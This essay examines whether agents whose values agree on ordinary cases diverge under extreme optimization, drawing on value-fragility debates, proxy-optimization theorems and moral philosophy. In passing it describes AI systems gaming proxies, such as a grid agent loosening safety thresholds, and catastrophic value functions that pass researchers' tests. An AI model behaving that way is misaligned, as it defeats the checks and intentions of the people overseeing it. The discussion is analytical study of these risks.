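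With weights of 9 to 1, Green still spends everything on beauty under the straight limit, and Red gets 1 point out of a possible 9. On the quarter circle, Red gets 18/√82 points out of a possible √82, or 22%. In general, with weights of w to 1, Red gets 1/w of his maximum under the straight limit and 2w/(w² + 1) of it on the quarter circle.

| Weights | Agreement on random changes | Red's share if a + b ≤ 1 | Red's share if a² + b² ≤ 1 | Lowest possible share |
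|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 97% | 91% | 99.5% | 83% |
| 2 to 1 | 80% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 9 to 1 | 57% | 11% | 22% | 1% |

The second column assumes that changes in every direction are equally likely. The last column applies to any feasible set in which neither good can fall below zero. With weights of 2 to 1, Red's score for any combination is between half and twice Green's. If Green's favourite is worth G to her, it is worth at least G/2 to Red. His own favourite is worth at most G to her, so at most 2G to him. Green's favourite therefore gives him at least a quarter of his maximum. He comes close to that minimum if beauty costs almost twice as much as happiness, because Green still buys only beauty and gets about half as much of it.

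Suppose Red weights happiness over beauty by 1.1 to 1, Green does the reverse, and a fixed budget trades one for the other at a constant one-for-one rate. Red would spend everything on happiness and Green would spend everything on beauty, yet if Green decided, Red would lose only 9% of the value she could have had by her own weights. So a small difference in priorities can lead to completely different choices without doing much harm.

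Diminishing returns have the same effect as a curved limit. If Red values 2√a + √b and Green values √a + 2√b, with a + b ≤ 1, the arithmetic is the same as for the quarter circle. Green spends a fifth of the resources on happiness (a), which gives Red 80% of the maximum value Red could get. If neither wanted more than one unit of either good, two units of resources would satisfy both completely.

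But diminishing returns protect Red only if they apply to everything Green wants. Suppose both value h units spent on health at √h points, and each also has a private project worth a tenth of a point per unit, without limit. With 25 units or fewer, both would spend everything on health, so they would never disagree. Given a million units, Green would spend 25 on health and 999,975 on her project. Red would still score 5, as he did with 25 units, but he could have scored about 100,000 if the rest had gone to his project. Carlsmith makes the general point that most of an agent's resources eventually go to whichever part of its values can use the most.

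### Leaving out a good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, considers agents that lack one human value entirely. *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by values inherited reliably and in detail from humans. For example, a mind with every human value except boredom might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted humanity's best feelings but didn't care whether they were true might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky adds that only some omissions would destroy all of the future's value, and leaves most of the defence of his argument to earlier posts.

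*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* points out that all these examples leave out a whole dimension of value. They are convincing if value is roughly a product of factors, where one zero cancels everything else. They provide much less evidence about an agent that has all the dimensions but weighs them slightly wrongly. *On the fragility of values* concludes that values are fragile in their initial definition but reasonably robust once fully spelled out.

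*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of an objective that leaves out something people value. People care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. Every attribute uses resources and has a lowest possible level. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and optimizes it.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that its proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one in the proxy.

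That need not be bad for people, since a missing attribute may matter very little. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when the loss has no limit. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. When this holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. The condition is met, for example, if each attribute yields less and less extra value per unit of resources as it grows.

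Diminishing returns protected Red when Green cared about both goods, because she bought some of each, but they increase the loss when an optimizer leaves a good out. Suppose people value happiness (a) and beauty (b) as √a + √b, the limit is a + b ≤ 1, and a robot maximizes a alone. People then get 1 point, or 71% of the 1.41 they would get from an even split. If they valued a + b instead, they would lose nothing, because the added happiness would fully replace the lost beauty.

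The model also assumes that every attribute competes for resources, which is often false. A participant in the discussion of *On the fragility of values* objected that a thing nobody maximizes can still exist in large quantities. For example, people today produce a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to. Red might get plenty of something that Green ignores if it is a by-product of what Green wants, or a means to it.

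### Neth's criticism

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts that missing attributes fall to their lowest level but argues that the condition for unlimited loss is both too weak and too strong.

The theorem is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm in the actual world. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither amount can be negative, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, this raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. It does harm only if the world starts at a better point, such as x = 3 and y = 3, where the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. The theorem implies that the outcome would be terrible if y could fall far enough, but y can't fall below zero.

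The condition is too strong because it rules out any value function with a lowest possible score. Optimizing a bad proxy can harm people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of at least one missing attribute, so optimizing the proxy can't reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and any feasible state that reduced it to the minimum would be worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

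This matches the difference between choosing the same best outcome and finding the other's choice acceptable. In Neth's example, the proxy's result is about 2.4 points below the best possible total of about 6.64, but 0.25 points above a start at x = 2 and y = 2. For Red and Green, with weights of 2 to 1 and a + b ≤ 1, Green's choice always leaves Red 1 point below his ideal. But if the world starts with 0.2 units of each good, Red's score rises from 0.6 to 1, and with 0.4 units of each, it falls from 1.2 to 1.

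Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep improving the world by regularly replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its importance, and people use proxies because they can't do that. This would be easier for Red and Green, since Green can ask Red how he likes the results so far.

### Agreement on almost every case

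Neth notes that a proxy can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. Cross and colleagues study such proxies, and also proxies that match human values on nearly all states of the world.

They first define an optimizer in general terms, as a function that takes an amount of optimizing power k, a target value function, and the probabilities of different states of the world before it acts, and returns new probabilities. With zero power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected score on the target. As power grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any score below the maximum approaches 1, and the expected score approaches the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

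An agent's value function is catastrophic for people if every optimizer that pursues it, from any starting probabilities, eventually brings expected human value to its minimum. It is partially catastrophic if expected human value ends up no higher than some chosen level below the maximum. Cross and colleagues ask whether a catastrophic function could pass a test by researchers who deploy an agent if its value function is close enough to the human one. They use three frameworks that define "close enough" differently.

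In a finite world, the agent passes the test if it disagrees with people about no more than a given share of states. When people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic function can pass if the test allows even one mistake.

In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People score the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. The agent gives the first three settings the same scores as people do, but scores the collision at 1. If all four settings are equally likely initially, expected human value is 0.5. A Boltzmann optimizer with k = 10 raises the chance of a collision to 70% and lowers expected human value to 0.26. At k = 50, the chance exceeds 99%. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and scoring just one of them wrongly can be enough to cause the same failure.

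The test can be less strict if people consider some states perfect. An optimizer might then settle on one of those states unless the agent misjudges all of them and also misjudges a terrible one.

In a continuous world, states are points in a space with any number of dimensions, and neither value function has sudden jumps. The agent passes if it has less than a β chance of disagreeing with people by more than α about a randomly drawn state. However small α and β are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic value function still passes.

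The proof constructs a function that passes the test but has its highest point at the state people consider worst. It starts with a copy of the human value function and lowers the highest scores by less than α. It then adds a thin spike that rises to the maximum score at the worst state, and a narrow dip elsewhere so that the function still uses the whole scale from 0 to 1. The function passes because the spike and the dip can be so thin that a random draw lands in either with a probability below β. A strong enough optimizer will still find the spike.

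In a world with many dimensions, random testing can miss the spike even if it isn't very thin. In ten dimensions, a ball whose radius is a tenth of the world's width fills only about one four-billionth of the space, so random tests would almost never land in it. An arrangement of atoms has far more than ten dimensions.

Cross and colleagues concede that they prove only that such functions exist and have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spiked function as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to suit people well. Calculating the likelihood would require knowing how probable training makes each value function. An obvious starting point is to assume that training favors simple functions, but the result depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

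Marklund and colleagues come closer to a claim about likelihood, because their theorem concerns average performance. They point out that a designer can usually fix a particular failure after noticing it. In their example, an agent managing an energy grid tries to reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. The designers could forbid that, but they can't list every such failure in advance. The theorem still depends on the doubtful assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated.

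In a world of shared goods, the agent's score increases with every attribute that people value, and the agent may trade them off in any way. This rules out the spike, since the agent can't prefer a state with less of everything. It always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

Cross and colleagues prove that the worst point on this frontier determines how bad the result can be. A value function that increases in every attribute can lead to a score of η or less if and only if people give some frontier point a score of η or less. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it could still serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to the minimum.

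The worst frontier point for Red on his quarter circle is all beauty and no happiness, which gives him 45% of his maximum. Green's actual weights give him 80%, so an agent would need much stranger priorities than hers to bring him down to 45%. No agent could reduce him to the worst feasible state here, because that state has none of either good and isn't on the frontier. Total catastrophe requires a feasible state that is neither better nor worse than any other in all respects, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but unnatural.

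This result covers agents that would trade any amount of happiness for a trace of beauty, so it doesn't show that small differences in trade-off rates are dangerous. The calculation for Red and Green shows that small differences aren't dangerous when value functions are weighted sums and no good falls below zero. On the Moral Machine, countries tend to favor the same things but give them different weights. That pattern would be dangerous only if some of these differences were large or grew in extreme cases.

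### What divides the two sides

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that small differences in values need not be disastrous. Different people would probably still have somewhat different values after any amount of reflection, so human values form a region rather than a point. Even one person might end up in different parts of that region depending on how their reflection went. If an AI's values fall inside the region, a future the AI chose should on average be no worse for someone than a future another human chose.

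This is a good reply to the claim that an AI needs exactly the right values, but it doesn't show that the region is safe. Grace grants that a future chosen by someone else might still be a huge loss for you, in which case the problem wouldn't be limited to AI.

Grace also compares Yudkowsky's argument about values to the claim that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, but a system that learns from a lot of data probably won't. Grace asks what a disastrous small error would look like, and whether valuing satisfaction slightly more than joy across the cosmos would be a moral disaster.

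The analogy works for an AI that produces typical faces. Grace recalls seeing one generated face made of neon green goo and expects that developers could make such errors very rare. Making them rare is enough if the system draws faces at random, but an optimizer searches for the highest-scoring face and will choose the goo if it scores highest, however rare it is.

Scarce resources can also create conflict between goals that seem compatible. In another of Grace's examples, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with red cubes, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes Grace's observation that maximizing a value function seems to create an interest in controlling everything, alongside Carlsmith's comparison of the two kinds of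 utilitarian. But Grace doubts that useful AI systems have to be such maximizers.

Carlsmith separates the question of whether people with slightly different psychologies would reach the same values after enough reflection from the question of whether slightly different values, once settled, lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimization. The answer to either could be yes while the answer to the other is no. Carlsmith also suspects that the paperclip example makes fragility look more plausible than it is, because a desire for paperclips is nothing like human values. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of honesty might need far more optimization pressure before its choices differed badly from those of an honest AI.

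The two sides make different assumptions about where the values are close. Suppose Green's score for every possible outcome is within 0.01 of Red's. Green's favourite outcome then scores at most 0.02 below Red's favourite on Red's scale, because their scores for each of these two outcomes differ by at most 0.01. Optimization pressure can't push the loss above 0.02, so Grace is right about values that are close everywhere. The spike shows that the loss can be total if the scores are close for nearly all outcomes but not every one.

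Agreement on ordinary cases is evidence of the weaker kind of closeness. To expect the stronger kind, Red needs a reason to think that whatever makes Green agree with him about visiting a sick friend would also make her agree with him about outcomes neither of them has considered.

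## Agreement on cases without agreement on reasons

In 1974, the United States set up a National Commission to draw up rules for research on human subjects. *Public Moral Discourse* attributes its creation largely to well-publicized abuses. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on its staff, recalled that the eleven commissioners usually agreed, even on quite detailed recommendations (quoted in Benjamin 1995, *The Value of Consensus*). But when they asked themselves which principles justified a recommendation, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. Toulmin wrote that they knew what they had agreed on, but "they could not agree why they agreed about it".

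Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, later defended casuistry, the practice of judging a new case by comparing it with clear ones. In *The Abuse of Casuistry*, they argue that moral understanding lies mainly in recognizing typical examples of kindness, cruelty, honesty or lying, which even a small child can judge at a glance. Comparison works well when a new case closely resembles a clear one. But an outcome unlike anything people have seen may resemble one clear case in some respects and a different one in others, and the examples alone aren't enough to determine which resemblance matters.

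The commissioners did agree on some principles. As Beauchamp points out, Congress had told them to look for basic principles of research ethics, and they eventually named three. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice governs the choice of subjects. But the principles have no assigned weights, so two commissioners could endorse all three and still disagree about a trial that would endanger a few poorly informed volunteers and probably save thousands of patients.

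### Sunstein and Rawls

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that courts depend on this kind of agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes judges who agree on a result and on a narrow reason for it without settling any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he adds that people also reach the opposite kind of agreement, endorsing an abstraction such as freedom of speech while disagreeing about what it requires. The National Commission seems to have reached both kinds.

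Long before Sunstein, John Stuart Mill noticed that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends. Sunstein's Tanner lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with Mill's passage on this.

Suppose two judges agree that a factory owner must compensate a worker injured by a badly maintained machine. One wants to deter carelessness, and the other thinks people should repair the harm they do. They can rule that owners must maintain their machines without agreeing on why. Then a machine injures another worker, and making it safe would have cost the owner far more than all the injuries it would ever cause. The first judge sees no carelessness to deter, but the second still thinks the owner should repair the harm. Their earlier agreement was real, but it covered only cases in which both reasons applied.

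Sunstein values these agreements because they keep society stable and let people with different views show each other respect. He doesn't claim that they predict how the same people would decide a different kind of case.

John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus is more ambitious, because it concerns principles of justice rather than single decisions. As Benjamin explains it, people with different religious and philosophical outlooks can each find support in their own outlook for the same conception of justice. One person may accept it on religious grounds, another on Kant's and a third on Mill's.

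This agreement could cover many new cases, as long as they are questions of justice. But how to use a galaxy's matter also depends on what makes a life or a world good, and Rawls expects people to keep disagreeing about that. For example, two citizens can support equal freedom of worship all their lives without finding out whether they would both want a universe full of worshippers.

Even a much smaller change can end an agreement. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that had to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse them on religious grounds. The committee could not agree on what to do when the patient was pregnant. Some members thought she had the same right to refuse as any other adult Witness. Some doctors considered the fetus a second patient and could not in good conscience let her refuse a transfusion that would save her life. After two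 years and several reversals, the committee gave up on a rule, described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her doctor.

With other adult patients, the right to control one's own body and the duty to protect a second patient don't conflict, so nobody on the committee had to decide which mattered more. Pregnancy is hardly an extreme case. The members kept changing their positions, which suggests that some of them started without a settled view.

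### Parfit's mountain

The philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that people's reasons would converge too. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral traditions condemn the same acts. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, summarizes the argument, which compares three tests for moral principles:

- Kantians, in Parfit's version, follow the principles that everyone could rationally will.
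- Rule consequentialists follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
- Contractualists follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit thinks that everyone has reasons to want whatever is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. If so, everyone could rationally will the rule consequentialist's principles. Parfit argues that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, and probably also the only ones nobody could reasonably reject. He concludes that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". McNaughton and Rawling, in *Parfit’s ‘Triple Theory’ and its Troubles*, report that he took this convergence as encouraging evidence that he was on the right track.

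If Parfit is right, the agreement extends far beyond daily life. Baumann takes the thesis to cover every act, past, present and future. Parfit never says explicitly whether it also holds in every possible world, but some of his later remarks suggest he thought it does.

Suppose an agent could painlessly kill everyone alive and replace them with beings whose lives would go much better. A rule consequentialist who cares only about total happiness would probably accept a principle that allows this. A contractualist would point out that the people about to die seem to have excellent grounds for rejecting it. The Kantian's answer depends on whether everyone could rationally will their own replacement, and so on Parfit's premise about reasons. That premise is fairly easy to believe when the best outcome requires rich people to give up some luxuries and stop overheating the atmosphere, as Parfit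 recommends in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *On What Matters, Volumes I and II*. It is much harder to believe when the best outcome requires everyone to die.

Parfit could reply that such a replacement would not be best, but he would need a further claim about what is valuable, which the three tests don't provide. Carlsmith's classical and negative utilitarians both want principles that make things go best, so both could accept Parfit's theory and still disagree about whether the best universe is full of happy people or empty.

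Parfit revised each of his three theories in response to problems and objections, and cared more about finding its best form than about staying true to Kant or anyone else. Theories adjusted to fit the same cases will agree on those cases. Parfit also gives an argument linking the theories, which is better evidence of convergence than a good fit, but critics from all three traditions have complained that he reached agreement only by favouring one of the other two.

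Baumann grants that the theories converge on which acts are right, but objects that they would still disagree about why. A consequentialist would point to an act's results, and a Kantian to whether everyone could will the principle behind it. He compares this with underdetermination in science, where incompatible theories account for the same evidence. He borrows the example of a passenger waiting for a late train, who thinks of engine trouble, a staff shortage and a signal failure, all of which fit what she knows.

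Baumann is mainly interested in theories that no evidence could distinguish. Such theories would not threaten moral agreement, because if two of them gave the same verdict on every possible act, it would make no practical difference which one a powerful agent followed. The passenger's situation is more worrying. Her explanations fit equally well only because she has seen so little, and they imply different things about the next train.

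### Machery on unusual cases

Philosophers usually try to decide between rival theories by describing an imaginary situation and asking what people would say about it. LSE Review of Books' *Philosophy Within its Proper Bounds* (2017) explains that the situation has to be strange because the theories agree about everyday cases. The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks this strangeness makes the answers worthless as evidence.

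In his summary of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery reports that answers to most of the philosophical cases researchers have tested vary with people's culture, gender or other characteristics, or with details such as the wording and order of the questions. These effects are rarely very large, but they can add up. He infers that judgments about most of the tested cases are unreliable, and that judgments about most untested cases probably are too. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about a case unless they know it is an exception.

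Machery thinks that people are good at telling right from wrong, and knowledge from ignorance, in ordinary circumstances. He suggests that philosophers' cases cause trouble because they are unusual, because their irrelevant details are hard to separate from the point, and because they split up features that normally go together.

Suppose a woman reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. A belief held on good grounds is normally true for a reason connected with those grounds, but hers is true by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case and ask whether she knows the time. Metapsychology's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* gives a moral example. Physical violence does more harm than good in everyday life, but in some philosophical cases, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people, it does more good than harm.

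*Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, by the philosopher Herman Cappelen, objects that a case can be unusual without being disturbing. This seems right. Few people have met a burglar on stilts, but nobody would find one hard to judge. Separating features that normally go together is probably the more serious problem, and it affects some extreme cases much more than others. Saving a million people from drowning is far outside anyone's experience but separates no such features, whereas Alexander's universe of rats on heroin contains pleasure without friendship, achievement or understanding.

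If Machery is right, it is harder to find out what people value. To learn whether someone values pleasure for its own sake or only together with those other things, a researcher has to ask about a case in which pleasure occurs without them, and people's answers are least trustworthy in that kind of case.

### How much intuitions vary between groups

Machery's argument depends partly on how much judgments differ between groups, and the philosopher Joshua Knobe reads that evidence very differently. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, he cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants. In many of them, a pattern first seen among Western adults also appeared in other cultures or in small children. For example, both adults and four-year-olds are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful.

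Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused Knobe of cherry-picking. In a couple of afternoons, with suggestions from colleagues, they listed 100 studies by 205 researchers that found differences, including ten on the same side-effect pattern. They put the total sample at more than 40 million people, but note that it falls to about 93,000 without the three largest studies. The largest, the Moral Machine, collected 39.61 million decisions, and they counted each decision as a different person.

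Neither count can settle the question. Stich and Machery included only studies that found a difference, so their 100 studies can't show how common such findings are, and Knobe's 30 were not a random sample. A count also ignores the size of the differences. The Moral Machine is on Stich and Machery's list because it found differences between countries, but nearly all of them leaned the same way.

In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, his answer to an earlier version of the criticism, Knobe argues that a study can find a statistically significant difference between two groups and still mainly show how similar they are. He also cites later studies that failed to find differences reported in early ones. Stich and Machery reply that those failures concern just two provocative papers, and that, as far as they know, nobody has published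 an attempt to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that support Knobe's view.

Stich and Machery have persuaded Knobe that philosophers often judge cases differently from everyone else. They describe two experiments with about 1,800 academics, in which the philosophers' judgments about knowledge differed dramatically from those of other professors and of the public. Knobe accepts that this counts as a demographic difference. The people who write about extreme outcomes may therefore be a poor guide to what others would say.

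Knobe also suggests that moral judgments may vary more across cultures than the judgments in his other examples. Most of the striking similarities he describes concern knowledge, intention or personal identity. Parents teach their children right and wrong, perhaps differently in different cultures, whereas they don't teach them about stopped clocks. It isn't clear what this implies for extreme outcomes, because no culture teaches children what to do with a galaxy, but people would probably still judge that question with moral ideas they learned at home.

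### Divided in the same way everywhere

Knobe's more recent evidence is about questions that divide people. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reanalysed a large international study of free will. Participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and said whether someone there could have free will. Overall, 47% said yes and 53% said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world. In another case, a shipwrecked sailor saves himself by pushing another man off a floating plank. Some people blamed the sailor heavily and others hardly at all, and men and women were divided in much the same way.

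In another example, about names, John has heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem. In the story, a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the credit. Participants must decide whether John means Gödel or Schmidt when he says "Gödel". An early study found that most Asian participants chose Schmidt, while Westerners were divided. Later studies found a much smaller difference. Across this and similar stories, Westerners chose the person who bears the name in 56% of their answers, and Asian participants did so in 45%.

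With those figures, two randomly chosen Westerners would give the same answer about 51% of the time, and a Westerner and an Asian about 49% of the time. Culture makes almost no difference because two people from the same place already agree only about as often as two coin tosses would match. So even if Knobe is right that intuitions are remarkably stable across groups, that stability doesn't show that people agree morally. A value function that represented humanity fairly on such a question would still go against the views of about half the people in every country.

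Knobe says he doesn't know why the divisions are so similar. He discusses the possibility that each person is conflicted, with one mental process favouring one answer and another favouring the opposite. In an experiment he ran with Shaun Nichols, most people said that nobody in a fully determined universe could be morally responsible for their actions. But when another group read that a man in this universe had killed his wife and children, most said he was fully responsible. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that many individuals hold contradictory beliefs.

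### Hare's two levels

Decades before these experiments, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare explained why moral intuitions should fail in strange cases. His *Moral Conflicts* (1978) distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned as children, such as not lying and not killing the innocent. The principles have to be simple, or nobody could learn them or apply them under pressure. At the critical level, people examine a situation in all its detail and look for a judgment they could accept whichever position they occupied in it.

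Hare imagines two beings who each use only one level of moral thinking. The "archangel" needs no intuitions because it has unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, while the "prole" has only intuitions. Everybody is a bit of both. Good intuitions are the ones that bring people's conduct as close as possible to what the archangel would choose.

For this purpose, common cases matter much more than rare ones. Hare compares moral principles to a rule about wearing seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it makes sense to wear one, and the exceptions don't count against the rule. He therefore dismisses a standard objection to utilitarianism, in which a sheriff hangs an innocent man to produce the best consequences and nobody will find out. He argues that decent people are appalled because a good upbringing taught them to hate killing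 the innocent, and that their horror doesn't show the utilitarian is wrong.

Hare gives an example in which guilt is clearly misleading. A man smuggles a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lies to the border guards. He is certain that he ought to lie but feels guilty anyway. By the same reasoning, the religious believer's disgust at the utilitarian's favourite universe is weak evidence that the universe is bad, since the believer would probably feel disgusted whether or not it was.

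Hare ignores bizarre cases because they hardly ever happen. This is a good reason for a parent deciding what to teach a child, or for anyone choosing whether to wear a seat belt. It doesn't apply to a powerful optimizer, which will pick an exception, however rare, if it scores highest.

Where Machery recommends suspending judgment, Hare expects critical thinking to take over and is confident that it leads everyone to the same conclusions. He says a clear-headed Kantian and a clear-headed utilitarian would agree once they distinguished the two levels. On his account, however, critical thinking produces the judgments of an act-utilitarian, so the Kantian would have to change position more than the utilitarian. Many Kantians would deny that the logic of moral language requires this. People using Hare's method must also imagine themselves in the position of everyone affected, which is hard to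 do when the choice determines who will exist.

### Two readings of a clash

Suppose the believer and the utilitarian imagine a universe full of blissful rats, and one is horrified while the other is delighted. Like Mr. Red and Ms. Green, they may have had different values all along without noticing. If so, discussing more ordinary cases would not bring them closer to agreement, and if one of them decides what happens, the other loses.

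Machery considers the possibility that people who seem to disagree about a case merely mean different things by the same word. But if Red and Green mean different things by "happiness" and an agent fills the world with what Green means, Red still doesn't get what he wanted.

Another possibility is that neither the believer nor the utilitarian has a settled value that covers such a universe, because the cases they learned from never separated pleasure from friendship and purpose. Their answers would then depend on which feature the question brought to mind. The believer might have been less horrified if someone had described the rats' contentment before mentioning the heroin.

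Researchers would have to question the same people more than once to tell these readings apart. A single survey is not enough, and neither are stable results across countries. If 47% of people say yes everywhere and every year, the same people may be saying yes each time, or equal numbers may be switching in each direction.

Both readings can also be true of the same argument. A philosopher who has defended utilitarianism for thirty years may well have a settled view about the rats, while the believer is thinking about them for the first time. An agent that gave their answers equal weight would average a considered judgment with a first reaction.

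## What moral theories recommend when resources are vast

Most people have never considered a universe filled with blissful rats, so they may have no settled view of it. But a moral theory applies even to cases nobody has encountered, and anyone can work out what it implies about them. We can therefore compare theories to see fairly precisely where those that give the same advice today would disagree.

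### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only good and bad experiences count. Preference-satisfactionists think a life goes well if the person gets what she wants. Supporters of an objective list think knowledge, friendship, appreciating beauty and similar goods also make a life better, whether or not they bring pleasure.

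In practice, all three accounts favour giving people health, money and education. If a doctor cures a woman's back pain, her days become more pleasant, she gets something she wanted, and she can go back to her friends and her books. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) calls this agreement a contingent fact about our world. If a civilization could design new kinds of beings, the three accounts could favour different choices.

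Suppose an agent has a galaxy to fill. It could build "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or autonomy. It could build beings that want very little, always get it and feel almost nothing. Or it could create people who fall in love, make discoveries and are sometimes miserable. A hedonist would choose the happiness machines and regard the people as a huge waste of matter. An objective list theorist would choose the people and might think the machines lacked almost everything of value. A simple preference theory could rank the beings with easily satisfied desires highest.

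Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the accounts agree today because philosophers keep the ones that fit common intuitions about practical cases, and evolution and competition have made those intuitions fairly uniform. But there are many elegant ways to extend those intuitions beyond practical cases, just as many functions pass through the same few points and differ wildly elsewhere. For example, y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both give 0, 1 and 2 when x is 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 730. Subtracting the extra term instead gives −710.

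The same problem arises in Kripke's puzzle about addition. But nobody uses quaddition, his alternative to addition, whereas all three accounts of wellbeing have defenders who started from much the same ordinary cases. Their disagreement is some evidence that people extend moral concepts less uniformly than they extend "plus". The evidence is limited because philosophers look for disagreements professionally, and other people might extend their intuitions more similarly.

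### How many people there should be

People who agree about wellbeing can still disagree about how much of it there should be and how many lives it should be spread over. On the total view, the best population has the largest sum of wellbeing. On the average view, it has the highest wellbeing per person. On a critical-level view, each life counts by how far its wellbeing is above a fixed positive level, and lives below that level count against the population.

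When two options contain the same number of people, all three views rank them identically, since the average is the total divided by that number and the critical-level score is the total minus a constant. A doctor choosing between two treatments, for example, doesn't need to know which view she holds. The choice of view matters when a decision changes the number of people. *Population Ethics* mentions decisions about how many children to have and how much to worry about human extinction.

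In this example, the critical level is 5.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Wellbeing per person | 100 | 2 |
| Score on the total view | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Score on the average view | 100 | 2 |
| Score on the critical-level view | 950 billion | −3 trillion |

B is twice as good as A on the total view, but on the critical-level view it is worse than having no people at all. A is better than B at any critical level above about 1.01. Parents who expect their child's wellbeing to be 60 will rarely find out whether their critical level is 0, 1 or 5, because 60 is well above all three.

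An agent with vast resources has to choose how many lives to support, because the same matter can support a few lavish lives or many modest ones. Suppose a life that receives r units of resources has a wellbeing of √r − 1, and there are 4 million units. The best plan on the total view is a million lives, each with a wellbeing of 1. If a critical level of 9 is subtracted from each life's wellbeing before summing, the best plan is 10,000 lives, each with a wellbeing of 19. On the average view, it is a single life with all the units and a wellbeing of 1,999.

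The two larger populations show that one side of a disagreement can have much more to lose than the other. A supporter of the total view gives the 10,000 lavish lives 19% of the maximum score, which is disappointing but much better than nothing. A supporter of the critical level gives the million modest lives a score of −8 million and would prefer an empty universe. Multiplying the resources by a billion leaves the 19% unchanged but makes the negative score a billion times worse.

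### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit made the best-known objection to the total view in 1984. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, the total view implies that Population A is worse than any population of more than 100 trillion people who each have a wellbeing of 0.01.

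The other views also have implications that most people would reject. If everyone is in agony, with an average wellbeing of −50, the average view implies that adding people at −40 improves the world. On the critical-level view in the table, a billion people in torment at −100 are better than population B, whose members are all glad to be alive. No theory can avoid every problem of this kind. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay, mentions theorems showing that certain apparently obvious axioms of population ethics cannot all be true.

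For decades, many researchers nevertheless held that an adequate theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), a statement signed by 29 philosophers and economists, rejected this requirement. The signatories agreed that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They did not say that the conclusion is true or that the total view is right.

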